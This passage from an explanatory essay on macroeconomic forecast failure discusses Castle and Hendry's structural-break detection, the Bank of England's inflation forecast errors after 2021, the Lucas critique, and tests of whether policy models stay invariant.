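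Castle told INET Oxford, an Oxford University research institute, that the forecasts are very accurate "other than immediately after each unmodelled shift". That exception matters when there are four shifts in three years. Interest rates take a year or more to have much effect on inflation, so a central bank needs to know about shifts that have not happened yet. Early detection improves its forecasts, but only after a shift has happened.

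### Was the detection rule fixed in advance?

Castle and colleagues used only data from before each forecast date, but they made these "ex post" forecasts knowing that inflation had surged and then fallen. This would matter less if they had followed a fixed rule, but several steps required choices.

Castle and colleagues waited for two errors before modelling each of the first three breaks, but for only one before modelling the fourth, explaining that the method had worked well up to then. Relying on one error makes a false alarm much more likely. If there is no break, the chance of at least one error significant at the 1 per cent level in three years of monthly forecasts is about 30 per cent, compared with about 1 in 550 for two successive errors of that size with the same sign. These figures assume independent errors, but the equation's diagnostic tests suggest that its errors were correlated,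 so the true risks are probably higher.

They also chose the starting date of the second trend partly by looking at a chart, and moved it back to August 2021, two months before the first significant error. For the third break, they fitted a trend even though the two errors were almost the same size, which is what a one-off jump in prices would produce. The trend turned out to be right, but they did not identify it from growing errors.

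The shape of the trend probably matters most. Suppose the first error is 0.7 per cent of the price level, as in April 2021. A straight trend implies an error of 1.4 per cent in the second month, and a logarithmic one implies 1.1. The difference is only about one and a half times the standard deviation of the equation's residuals, so the second month's price figure is weak evidence for choosing between them. But after 16 months, the straight trend puts prices 11.2 per cent above the old path and the logarithmic trend only 2.9 per cent. In Castle and colleagues' simulations, the two shapes were about equally easy to detect. The forecast that inflation would peak and fall depended on choosing the logarithmic trend, which flattens over time.

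In their defence, the main tools are much older than the episode, and the first six errors were so large that almost any sensible rule would have flagged them. Castle and colleagues also report one test of the final equation on data that appeared after they had finished the original analysis, covering April to August 2024. The equation had an RMSFE of 0.43 per cent, and its forecasts were generally too low, but a Chow test did not reject them. Five months is a short test, and a stronger one would fix the number of errors, the significance level and the choice of trend in advance, then apply the rule to many price series, including some in which inflation spiked and quickly returned to normal. Abiry and colleagues say the method could be a valuable addition to the Bank's toolkit.

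### The Bank of England's explanation

In the Bank's report of January 2026, staff identified shocks that arrived after the August 2021 forecast and calculated how much of the forecast error each would account for, rather than looking for patterns in the errors. The largest error was 8.2 percentage points, in the last quarter of 2022.

Like many central banks, the Bank takes the future path of energy prices from financial markets. The path it used in August 2021 was 77 per cent too low for gas prices in the third quarter of 2022. When staff fed the actual energy prices into a model of the economy, the inflation forecast for the end of 2022 rose by about 4 percentage points, or half of the error. Higher prices for other imported goods explained almost 1 point under the Bank's usual assumptions. Staff attribute another 2 points to firms passing on those costs faster and more fully than usual.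 The Bank also raised interest rates by 5.15 points, when markets had expected only 0.45, which put downward pressure on inflation.

The energy estimate supports the view that much of the failure came from shocks the Bank could not have foreseen, though staff made the estimate with a model they had improved after the episode. The Bank lists the extra 2 points from import costs among the global factors that explain the peak, but they may reflect a structural break in Clements and Hendry's terms. If firms pass on costs more quickly than before, a relationship in the economy has changed, at least for a time.

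The RMSFE of the Bank's year-ahead inflation forecasts rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25. But the Bank finds that neither outside forecasters nor three statistical and economic models would have done significantly better over the whole decade. It concludes that much of the deterioration came from a more volatile economy rather than from specific faults in its approach.

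This comparison is good evidence that the Bank was not unusually bad at forecasting. It is weaker evidence against a structural break. A location shift would damage every forecast that returns to the old mean, so rivals of that kind would fail together. A better check is a rule that adapts quickly. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, compares the Bank with a no-change rule and an autoregression. Her summary statistics imply these results for year-ahead forecasts:

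| | Mean error, 2014–18 | RMSFE, 2014–18 | Mean error, 2019–23 | RMSFE, 2019–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | −0.54 | 1.06 | 1.36 | 3.38 |
| No-change rule | 0.00 | 1.54 | 1.37 | 4.21 |
| Autoregression | −0.42 | 1.29 | 1.49 | 3.89 |

All three sets of forecasts were too low on average in 2019–23. The no-change rule had the largest errors, although it should do well after a lasting shift. Its forecasts were far too low as inflation rose and far too high as it fell, because both changes were so quick. The episode therefore looks more like a large temporary shift than a permanent one. The Bank's errors also fit a temporary shift. Their median was −0.20, so more than half of its forecasts were too high even in this period, and a few very large misses made the average error positive.

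Coroneo's quarter-ahead figures also complicate the case for early detection. The Bank's forecasts at that horizon had a mean error of only 0.14 points and an RMSFE of about 0.9, against 2.3 for the no-change rule. The Bank adjusts its near-term forecasts for the latest information, such as changes in energy bills. The growing errors that Castle and colleagues describe come from their own trend equation. The Bank's published quarter-ahead forecasts alone would have given a much weaker signal.

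### Why inflation stayed high

How biased the Bank's forecasts look depends heavily on the period. In a 2024 study, the economists Kanngiesser and Willems found its inflation forecasts unbiased. *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England* (2024), an article about their work on the staff blog Bank Underground, says the sample covers forecasts made between late 2011 and early 2024. Inflation was often lower than forecast for a long stretch of those years and far higher for a short one. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, as with the American inflation forecasts that Rossi studied.

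Wage growth is a clearer case. The Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts were 0.8 points too high on average in 2015–19 and 3.1 points too low in 2022–25. Abiry and colleagues calculated the average error in every 16-quarter window, using a test that adjusts for the number of windows. They found that forecasts both one and two years ahead were significantly too high before the pandemic and significantly too low after it. But a four-year average changes slowly, and a two-year-ahead error is known only two years after the forecast, so the test is more useful for confirming a shift than for giving early warning.

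The Bank cannot easily explain these later errors. Since mid-2021, inflation has been nearly 2 percentage points higher on average than the two-year-ahead forecasts. Energy prices and the Bank's other assumptions account for little of this gap. Energy prices fell faster than the Bank assumed in its forecasts from November 2021 to August 2022, which should have made inflation lower than forecast.

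The Bank considers two explanations. The first is that the original shock took a long time to fade, because higher prices led workers to seek higher pay, which raised prices again. In one model, this effect added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. The second is a lasting change in how firms and workers set prices and wages. For example, workers may have become less willing to accept cuts in real pay.

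A third possibility may be that wage-setting changed without any break in the underlying relationship. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review*, an article by Hendry and John Muellbauer, cites research on 160 years of British data in which wages respond more strongly to prices when inflation is high. People can ignore inflation of 2 per cent but not of 10 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of price inflation passed into wages in 2022, but only 60 per cent in 2023. A linear model estimated when inflation was low would miss the stronger response, and this failure would look like a structural break, even though a model with the right nonlinear form would have constant parameters.

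The evidence is too limited to decide between these explanations. The Bank had only five three-year-ahead errors, and they overlap. Its policymakers had also raised their inflation forecasts to allow for persistence, which made the published errors smaller. The errors at the 2022 peak were much larger, but the persistence is still better evidence of structural change, because known shocks can explain most of the peak and little of the persistence.

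### Using errors in two variables

Errors in a second variable can narrow the list of causes. In *Learning from misses*, Bobasu and Pierluigi (2026) apply this idea to the European Central Bank's forecasts of growth and inflation. If people spend more than expected, output and prices should both be higher than forecast. If energy becomes scarce, prices should be higher and output lower. Errors with the same sign therefore suggest a demand shock, and errors with opposite signs suggest a supply shock.

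They count about 55 supply episodes and 45 demand episodes among the year-ahead forecasts over 2000–2025, excluding 2020. The counts alone are weak evidence, because if the two errors were unrelated, chance would produce at least 55 supply episodes out of 100 about 18 per cent of the time, and more often for overlapping forecasts. The method is more convincing for large errors, such as those after the energy shock of 2022, because small ones can easily have the wrong sign by chance.

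Bobasu and Pierluigi also use a small statistical model that includes forecast errors for energy inflation. They separate energy shocks from other supply shocks by assuming that the energy errors do not respond to the other shocks. They find that supply shocks, especially to energy, are the main source of systematic misses. The model leaves a sizeable part of the misses unexplained, which they think reflects supply shocks that it does not identify.

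The signs of the forecast errors do not show whether a shock will last. A spike in gas prices and a permanent loss of productivity both raise prices and lower output, so the forecaster still has to watch the errors that follow. The signs also cannot always separate a shock from a structural break. Since 2023, growth and inflation in the euro area have both tended to be lower than forecast. Under the simple rule, this pattern indicates weak demand, but Bobasu and Pierluigi suggest that inflation may have become more sensitive to spare capacity, or that higher interest rates had stronger effects than expected.

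The Bank of England's errors show both patterns. Inflation was much higher than the Bank forecast in August 2021, and growth in 2022 and 2023 was weaker, which fits a supply shock. Its forecasts from 2022 onwards were too low on average for both inflation and growth. The Bank attributes much of the surprise in growth to energy prices that fell faster than it had assumed and to higher government borrowing. Cheaper energy can explain the stronger growth but not the higher inflation. Stronger demand could explain both, as could cheaper energy combined with a change in how firms and workers set prices and wages.

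## What a failed forecast says about the model, the theory and the policy

Hendry argues that a serious forecast failure usually reveals a change in the economy, but that this does not make the model a bad one. He and his co-authors also argue that an economic theory can survive the failure of forecasts based on it, while the published reasoning behind a policy rarely does. Critics often agree that the economy changed, but they also conclude that the model was bad and that any theory or policy resting on it was wrong.

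### Can a good model forecast badly?

Castle and Hendry (2011), in *On not evaluating economic models by forecast outcomes*, give the most direct version of the argument:

1. A model is good if it represents the process that generated the data in the sample.
2. The accuracy of its forecasts also depends on how that process behaves after the forecast origin, and on the quality of the latest data.
3. The economy can shift for reasons that were absent from the sample, so a good model can forecast badly.
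4. A poor model can forecast well if the economy stays the same, or if the model happens to adapt quickly after a shift.
5. Forecast accuracy alone therefore cannot separate good models from bad ones.

The first premise matters most. Unless bad data or chance caused the failure, a model whose forecast failed must be wrong about the period it forecast. Castle and Hendry instead judge a model by how well it describes the past, which suits an economist who wants to understand how households and firms behave. Someone who bought the model for its forecasts could reasonably reject that standard.

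Their favourite example is Apollo 13. In April 1970 NASA forecast when the spacecraft would reach the Moon, but an oxygen tank exploded on the way and the crew never landed. Nobody took the failure as evidence against Newton's laws. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016) note in *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure* that NASA used the same laws and forecasting algorithms to track the damaged craft and bring the astronauts home.

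The example shows that a sound theory can produce a very bad forecast, but economic models don't automatically deserve the same trust as Newton's laws. Centuries of other evidence supported those laws, and NASA's next forecasts were right. A macroeconomic model has far less independent support, so an economist who blames a failed forecast on an outside event needs to show that the rest of the model still works once the event is included.

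In the running example, the forecaster can do this by adding a step to the equation at the date when the mean moved from 0 to 4 and checking whether the slope is still 0.5. With five years of quarterly data after the shift, this check would detect a fall in the slope to 0 more often than not, but it could easily miss a smaller change.

Hendry points out that a model can fail severely and still prove to have constant parameters when re-estimated, for instance on corrected data. In a related case, the British money-demand model that failed after 1984 measured the cost of holding money by the interest rate available elsewhere, although current accounts had begun to pay interest. Castle and Hendry report that when researchers used the difference between the two rates instead, with exactly the same coefficients, the forecasts were as accurate as the model's fit within the sample. The behaviour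 that the model described had apparently not changed. However, the researchers chose the new measure after the failure and adjusted it for the time people took to learn about the new accounts, an adjustment that gave them some freedom to fit the outcome.

### Good forecasts from a rule with no causes in it

Conversely, a rule can forecast well but explain nothing. Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, imagine an economy in which national output depends only on the exchange rate, then switches to depending only on the interest rate without the forecaster knowing. If the switch lowers average output growth from, for example, 3 to 1 per cent, a model based on the exchange rate keeps forecasting about 3 per cent. A rule that growth will equal last period's growth is right on average as soon as it has one observation from the new regime, even though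 last period's growth doesn't influence this period's in either regime.

Hendry (2016), in *Deciding between Alternative Approaches in Macroeconomics*, gives a real example using Japanese exports, which fell by about 70 per cent in 2008–9 after years of ordinary fluctuations. He estimated an autoregression on the earlier data and used it to forecast the annual change in exports for 2008–11. Differencing the same equation roughly halved the mean squared error of the forecasts, but it didn't help explain why Japan's customers had stopped buying.

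This matters for central banks and finance ministries, which need to know what will happen if they act. The no-change rule contains no interest rate, so it implies that raising rates has no effect. In Hendry and Mizon's example, the old model could still be the better guide to policy. If interest rates affect the exchange rate, the model gives an estimate of their effect on output, which is closer to the truth than zero as long as it has the right sign and is less than twice the true effect. Castle and Hendry quote the opposite view, that an inflation model is not a useful guide to policy unless it forecasts better than a simple rule without any theory.

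Hendry and Mizon list three faults that make a model unfit for policy. The model may be wrong about what causes what. The link between the policy and its target may not hold when a government tries to use it. Or the model's parameters may change when the policy does. A model can forecast badly without any of these faults. Their example is a detailed model of taxes and benefits, which may accurately calculate the revenue from a higher tax rate but forecast total revenue badly because nobody foresaw a fall in consumer spending.

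They therefore propose using a robust device for the basic forecast and the econometric model for the effect of the policy. Suppose y in the running example has settled around 4 after the location shift, and the government adopts a measure that subtracts 1 from y every period.

| Method | Forecast for the next period | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, including the measure | 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 | 3 |
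| No-change rule | 4 | 3 |
| No-change rule plus the model's policy effect | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 |

The combination is also right on average two periods ahead, when the measure's total effect in the model is −1.5 and y averages 2.5. But this accuracy depends on the slope still being 0.5. If the slope had fallen to 0 unnoticed, the two-period effect would be only −1.

### When failure should count against a model

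Castle and Hendry argue that forecasts cannot be used to distinguish good models from bad ones, because either kind can forecast well or badly. Forecasts cannot prove which kind a model is, but they can still provide useful evidence. Suppose that good models fail in one year out of ten and bad models in three out of ten. Each failure then triples the odds that a model is bad. Their stronger point is that a location shift makes nearly all equilibrium-correction models fail at the same time, whatever their quality. A failure is therefore poor evidence against a model if all such models share it, but much better evidence if the model's rivals avoid it.

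The philosopher and econometrician Aris Spanos argued in 2007 that a failed forecast can decide between rival explanations if they predict different outcomes, and Castle and colleagues accept this. For example, Newton's theory implies that a clock on a fast-moving satellite will keep time with one on the ground. The two clocks actually drift apart, and relativity explains the difference. No explosion or other accident caused the failure, so it counts against Newton's theory. British unemployment after 2008 is a weaker parallel from economics. The model based on interest rates and growth succeeded, which is a reason to prefer it to the model based on GDP growth alone.

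A model that keeps failing may also have left out something important, as Hendry's work on British consumer spending illustrates. He, James Davidson, Frank Srba and Stephen Yeo published an equation in 1978 in which spending depends on income and inflation. Hendry and Mizon re-estimated a version of it and tested its forecasts for the eight quarters from mid-1974, just after the first oil crisis. The F-statistic was 0.79, which gives no sign of failure. Their model of spending and income without inflation reproduced the usual relation between the two but failed the forecast tests.

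The coefficients help to explain the difference. In the full equation, a lasting rise of 10 percentage points in annual inflation eventually lowers spending by roughly 8 per cent relative to income. Inflation rose steeply in the mid-1970s, so a model without inflation was bound to forecast too much spending. Hendry attributes the failure to a shift in the mean ratio of spending to income. It was still a sign that the smaller model lacked an important variable, and a researcher who dismissed the failure as an outside accident would have missed this. The larger equation's success is less impressive than a true forecast would have been, because its variables were chosen when the data for these years were already available.

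### Does the defence protect models from evidence?

If a shift can excuse any failure, no failure will ever count against a model. Hendry raises a version of this worry: a critic might doubt the worth of models that fit well but still have a fair chance of failing later. He replies that research is progressive, in that economists learn what caused each break and include it in the next model, which then performs better when something similar happens.

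One of Hendry's examples is the threatened rise in purchase tax that upset his forecasts for early 1968. The 1978 equation included a dummy variable for this episode. In Hendry and Mizon's version, it raises spending by about 0.7 per cent in the first quarter of 1968 and lowers it by the same amount in the second. At first the dummy only removed a forecast failure, but Hendry reports that the same estimates later predicted the effects of introducing value added tax and of roughly doubling its rate in 1979.

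His other example is the demand for money in Britain between 1878 and 1993. Ericsson, Hendry and Kevin Prestwich needed a shift in their equation to account for the First World War, and the shift needed for the Second World War was about the same. When a dummy variable also fits a later period, that is evidence that the researchers have found a regular effect and not just patched over an unusual period.

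These cases only partly answer the worry. Tax rises and world wars happened more than once, so estimates from the first occurrence could help with the second. Such estimates cannot help with the first shock of a new kind, such as the lockdowns of 2020. Hendry also gives two successes without saying how many other dummies proved useless when a similar event occurred. Researchers could make the defence more convincing by stating in advance what would count against it. For example, they could predict the size of the effect next time, or name the coefficients that should remain constant once the model includes the shift.

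### The dispute over the Lucas critique

In the 1970s many economists took forecast failure as evidence against the older Keynesian models. Hendry and Mizon describe it as one of the driving forces behind the "rational expectations revolution", which replaced those models with ones where people forecast as well as the available information allows. In 1976 Robert Lucas gave a reason to expect the older models to break down. He argued that people adapt their decisions to the policies they face, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

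Suppose a government occasionally gives households a one-off tax rebate, and they spend 30 per cent of it. An economist who estimates this response might use it to predict how much households would spend if the government paid the rebate every year. But households might then treat it as regular income and spend 90 per cent, so the estimate, though correct under the old policy, would be far too low under the new one.

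Hendry has several objections to using this argument to explain forecast failure. People who cannot foresee shifts may rely on simple rules, such as expecting inflation to stay at its latest rate. The rule can stay the same when policy changes, even though its forecasts will differ, so an econometric model that includes the rule need not break. He grants that a large enough change in how inflation behaves could make people change the rule. He also distinguishes a new policy from a new setting of the old one. A central bank that raises its interest rate as it has often done before gives people no reason to behave differently.

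Lucas also assumes that people can work out how the economy behaves under the new policy. Hendry thinks this is impossible when nobody can foresee the economy's shifts. Finally, changed responses may have effects too small to notice, because a change in a slope hardly affects forecasts if the variable it multiplies averages zero.

This last objection makes the evidence harder to interpret, because if tests rarely detect changed responses, finding few of them is weak evidence that they are rare. That applies to the 1995 review by Ericsson and John Irons, which Hendry cites to support the view that the Lucas critique seldom matters in practice. Hendry acknowledges that such undetected changes are dangerous for policy.

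The two explanations can also describe the same event. If the annual rebate averages £100, a change in the response from 30 to 90 per cent raises average spending by £60, so Lucas's mechanism causes a location shift. If rebates and surcharges average zero over the years, the same change leaves average spending unchanged and only makes forecasts less precise. Hendry allows for this, writing that changed reactions do not themselves cause failure but might do so by inducing a shift in the mean. How often policy changes have caused forecast failure remains in dispute. The British consumption model failed because of inflation after an oil crisis, which supports Hendry, but one case cannot settle the question. Even if location shifts caused every failure of the 1970s, Lucas's warning about predicting the effects of a new policy would still hold.

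Hendry also uses this argument against rational expectations. Even the best possible expectation is wrong on average after an unforeseen location shift, and people could avoid the error only if they knew in advance how the distribution of the data would change. Castle and colleagues therefore say that when many central banks' theory-based models fail, the theory usually fails too, because the models follow so directly from it.

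This seems harsher than their treatment of other models. A central bank economist could also blame an unforeseeable accident and keep the theory. Location shifts directly contradict the assumption that people always plan as if they knew the distribution of future events, so Castle and colleagues have a better case against that assumption than against the rest of the models that use it, including how firms set prices.

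### Forecasts published with a story

Central banks usually publish their forecasts with an explanation of why they expect inflation to rise or fall, and often use the explanation to justify a decision. Hendry coined the word "forediction" in 2001 for a forecast combined with such a narrative. *Evaluating Forecasts, Narratives and Policy using a Test of Invariance* (Castle, Hendry and Martinez, 2017) gives an example from November 2009, when the Bank of England expected spare capacity to hold inflation down after a short-lived rise. The Bank kept interest rates at 0.5 per cent and decided to buy another £25 billion of assets. Two years later inflation was well above the central 90 per cent of the Bank's projected range, and growth was in the lowest band.

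Castle and colleagues propose four steps for judging a forediction:

1. Check that the narrative matches the numbers. Researchers have done this for the US Federal Reserve by turning the wording of its minutes into an index of expected growth, which closely tracked the staff's forecasts for 2006–10.
2. Test whether the forecasts failed systematically. If they did and the narrative matches them, the narrative has failed too.
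3. Ask whether the narrative justified a policy. If so, that justification has also failed.
4. Test whether the policy change itself caused the failure, because the model did not hold under the new policy.

Apollo 13 fits this scheme. After the explosion, NASA's predictions of when the crew would land and what the mission would achieve were wrong, but Newton's laws still held.

The cause of a forecast failure determines what else the failure refutes. Castle and colleagues reduce the general taxonomy of forecast errors to nine sources and work out what a systematic failure from each source would lead an observer to reject. They assume that the narrative closely matches the forecasts.

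| Source of the error | Is systematic failure likely? | What to reject if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Poor estimate of the equilibrium mean | Less likely | Narrative and policy |
| Misspecified equilibrium mean | Yes | Model, narrative and policy |
| Change in the equilibrium mean | Yes | Model, narrative and policy |
| Poor estimate of a slope | Less likely, and only if policy changes | Narrative and policy |
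| Misspecified slope | Yes, if policy changes | Model, narrative and policy |
| Change in a slope | Yes, if policy changes | Model, narrative and policy |
| Wrong data at the forecast origin | Yes | Narrative and policy |
| Omitted variable | Less likely | Model, narrative and policy |
| Unusual shocks | Less likely | Narrative and policy |

A wrong slope causes no systematic forecast error until the authority changes the average of the policy variable.

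An observer can reject the narrative and the policy without knowing why the forecast failed, since both appear in every row of the table. Whether to reject the model depends on the cause. If the forecast failed because statisticians published a wrong figure, for example, there is no reason to discard the model.

The table's row on changes in the equilibrium mean fits awkwardly with the Apollo argument. These changes are the main cause of forecast failure in Clements and Hendry's theory, and in the table they count against the model. The two positions are compatible if "model" in the table means the whole equation, including its old mean. That equation is no longer fit for forecasting, though its slopes and the theory behind it may be sound. But this makes the defence of failed models narrower than the Apollo example suggests, because after a location shift the forecaster can keep parts of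 the model but has to replace the mean.

### A failed narrative and a useful policy

Castle and colleagues illustrate the taxonomy with an artificial economy in which inflation depends on demand and world prices. Demand depends on the previous period's interest rate and other influences. The central bank's model leaves out world prices and the other influences, but correctly implies that raising the interest rate by 1 point lowers inflation by 1 point. Inflation averages 6 per cent, so the bank raises the rate by 1 point and forecasts 5 per cent.

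At that moment the economy changes. The effect of demand on inflation halves, the interest rate affects demand more strongly, and the coefficients on world prices and the other influences double. In one version the intercepts of both equations also rise. In the other they stay the same, and Castle and colleagues describe this as a case without a location shift. Their parameter values imply these averages once demand has responded to the higher rate:

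| | Intercepts rise | Intercepts stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast inflation | 5 | 5 |
| Average outcome | 8.25 | 6.75 |
| Mean error | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| Mean error if the bank had left the rate alone | 3 | 1.5 |

The bank's forecasts fail in both versions. In the second, the last row shows that most of the error would occur even without the policy change, to which Castle and colleagues attribute the failure. World prices and the other influences average 2, so doubling their coefficients raises average inflation from 6 to 7.5 per cent even if the interest rate stays the same. The changed slopes thus cause a location shift. The policy change adds only 0.25 to the error, because the true effect of the higher rate has become −0.75 instead of −1.

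The example also shows that a policy's justification can be wrong without the policy being harmful. The bank's narrative was clearly wrong, since inflation rose when it had promised a fall. But inflation would have been 0.75 points higher without the rate increase, and a better forecast would have led the bank to raise the rate further. The Bank of England's asset purchases in 2009 are similarly hard to judge, because high inflation later made them look unwise, while weak growth made them look more necessary.

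Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent argued in 2012 that bad forecasters can be good policymakers. They were defending the Federal Reserve's policy committee, whose forecasts had looked worse than its staff's. In their account, the committee's forecasts describe a bad outcome that it wants its policy to withstand, not the outcome it considers most likely. If so, the committee can make large forecast errors and still set policy carefully.

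Castle and colleagues accept the possibility but think it less likely when forecasts fail systematically. They cite work by Tara Sinclair, Pao-Lin Tien and Edward Gamber on 2007–8, when the Federal Reserve's staff forecast too much growth and inflation. Using a formula that links interest rates to forecasts, Sinclair and her co-authors estimated that these errors amounted to a monetary tightening of about 7 percentage points and reduced growth by almost 1.5 points. That estimate depends on whether the formula fairly describes how the committee used the forecasts, which Ellison and Sargent question.

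### Testing a policy model in advance

A central bank would prefer to know before it acts whether its model will hold. Castle and colleagues propose a test based on the effects of earlier policy changes. They call a model invariant if its parameters stay the same when the policy variable shifts. The test has two stages:

1. Model the policy variable on its own, and search for past location shifts in it with step indicators. Nielsen and Qian (2025), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Gauge and Power of Step-Indicator Saturation*, have since developed large-sample theory to guide the settings of this search.
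2. Add the steps found to the equation for the target, such as inflation, and test whether they are jointly significant.

If the equation correctly describes how the target responds to policy, it already accounts for the effects of past policy shifts, and the extra steps should be insignificant. If they are significant, the target moved by a different amount than the model implied.

In the simulations, a policy variable z and a target y move together under an unchanged policy, with y about 2 higher whenever z is 1 higher. A regression therefore finds a slope of 2. But when the authority moves the average of z by 1, the average of y changes by less than 2. This could happen if policymakers had been reacting to news that also affected y. Each sample has 100 observations, and the average of z shifts after the 80th. With both stages at the 1 per cent level, the test detected the problem this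 often:

| Size of the policy shift, in standard deviations of z | y moves by 1.75 | y moves by 1.5 | y moves by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 57% | 91% |
| 2 | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| 4 | 91% | 100% | 100% |

When the model was invariant, the test rarely rejected it. The rejection rate was 0.6 to 1.1 per cent, whether the policy variable stayed stable, shifted in mean or became more volatile. Having to search for the date of the policy shift made the test somewhat less powerful. For the smallest shift and the smallest discrepancy, it detected the problem 13 per cent of the time, but would have done so 27 per cent of the time if the date had been known.

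The test works only if policy shifted during the sample. If the average interest rate never moved, the second stage has nothing to check. Passing the test on ordinary rate changes is also little guide to untried policies, to which Lucas's warning applies most strongly.

A rejection also doesn't identify the cause. People may have changed their behaviour in response to the policy, as Lucas feared. But Hendry notes that a model can also break down "precisely when the policy is changed" because it leaves out a variable correlated with the policy. Another break may also have happened at the same time. Castle and colleagues applied their test to a longer sample from the artificial economy, which included an earlier episode of the second kind, with unchanged intercepts. The test strongly rejected invariance, but most of the error in that episode came from other coefficients that changed at the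 same time, and very little came from the altered effect of the interest rate. The rejection was a correct warning that the model had not held in that episode, but it did not show that the policy was responsible.

If the bank ignores the warning, it can still repair its forecasts after they fail. In the artificial economy, Castle and colleagues used a single forecast error to correct the later forecasts, which then easily passed a Chow test. The correction did not change the model's estimate of the interest rate's effect, so a bank that relied on the Chow test would have had no reason to revise its policy advice.
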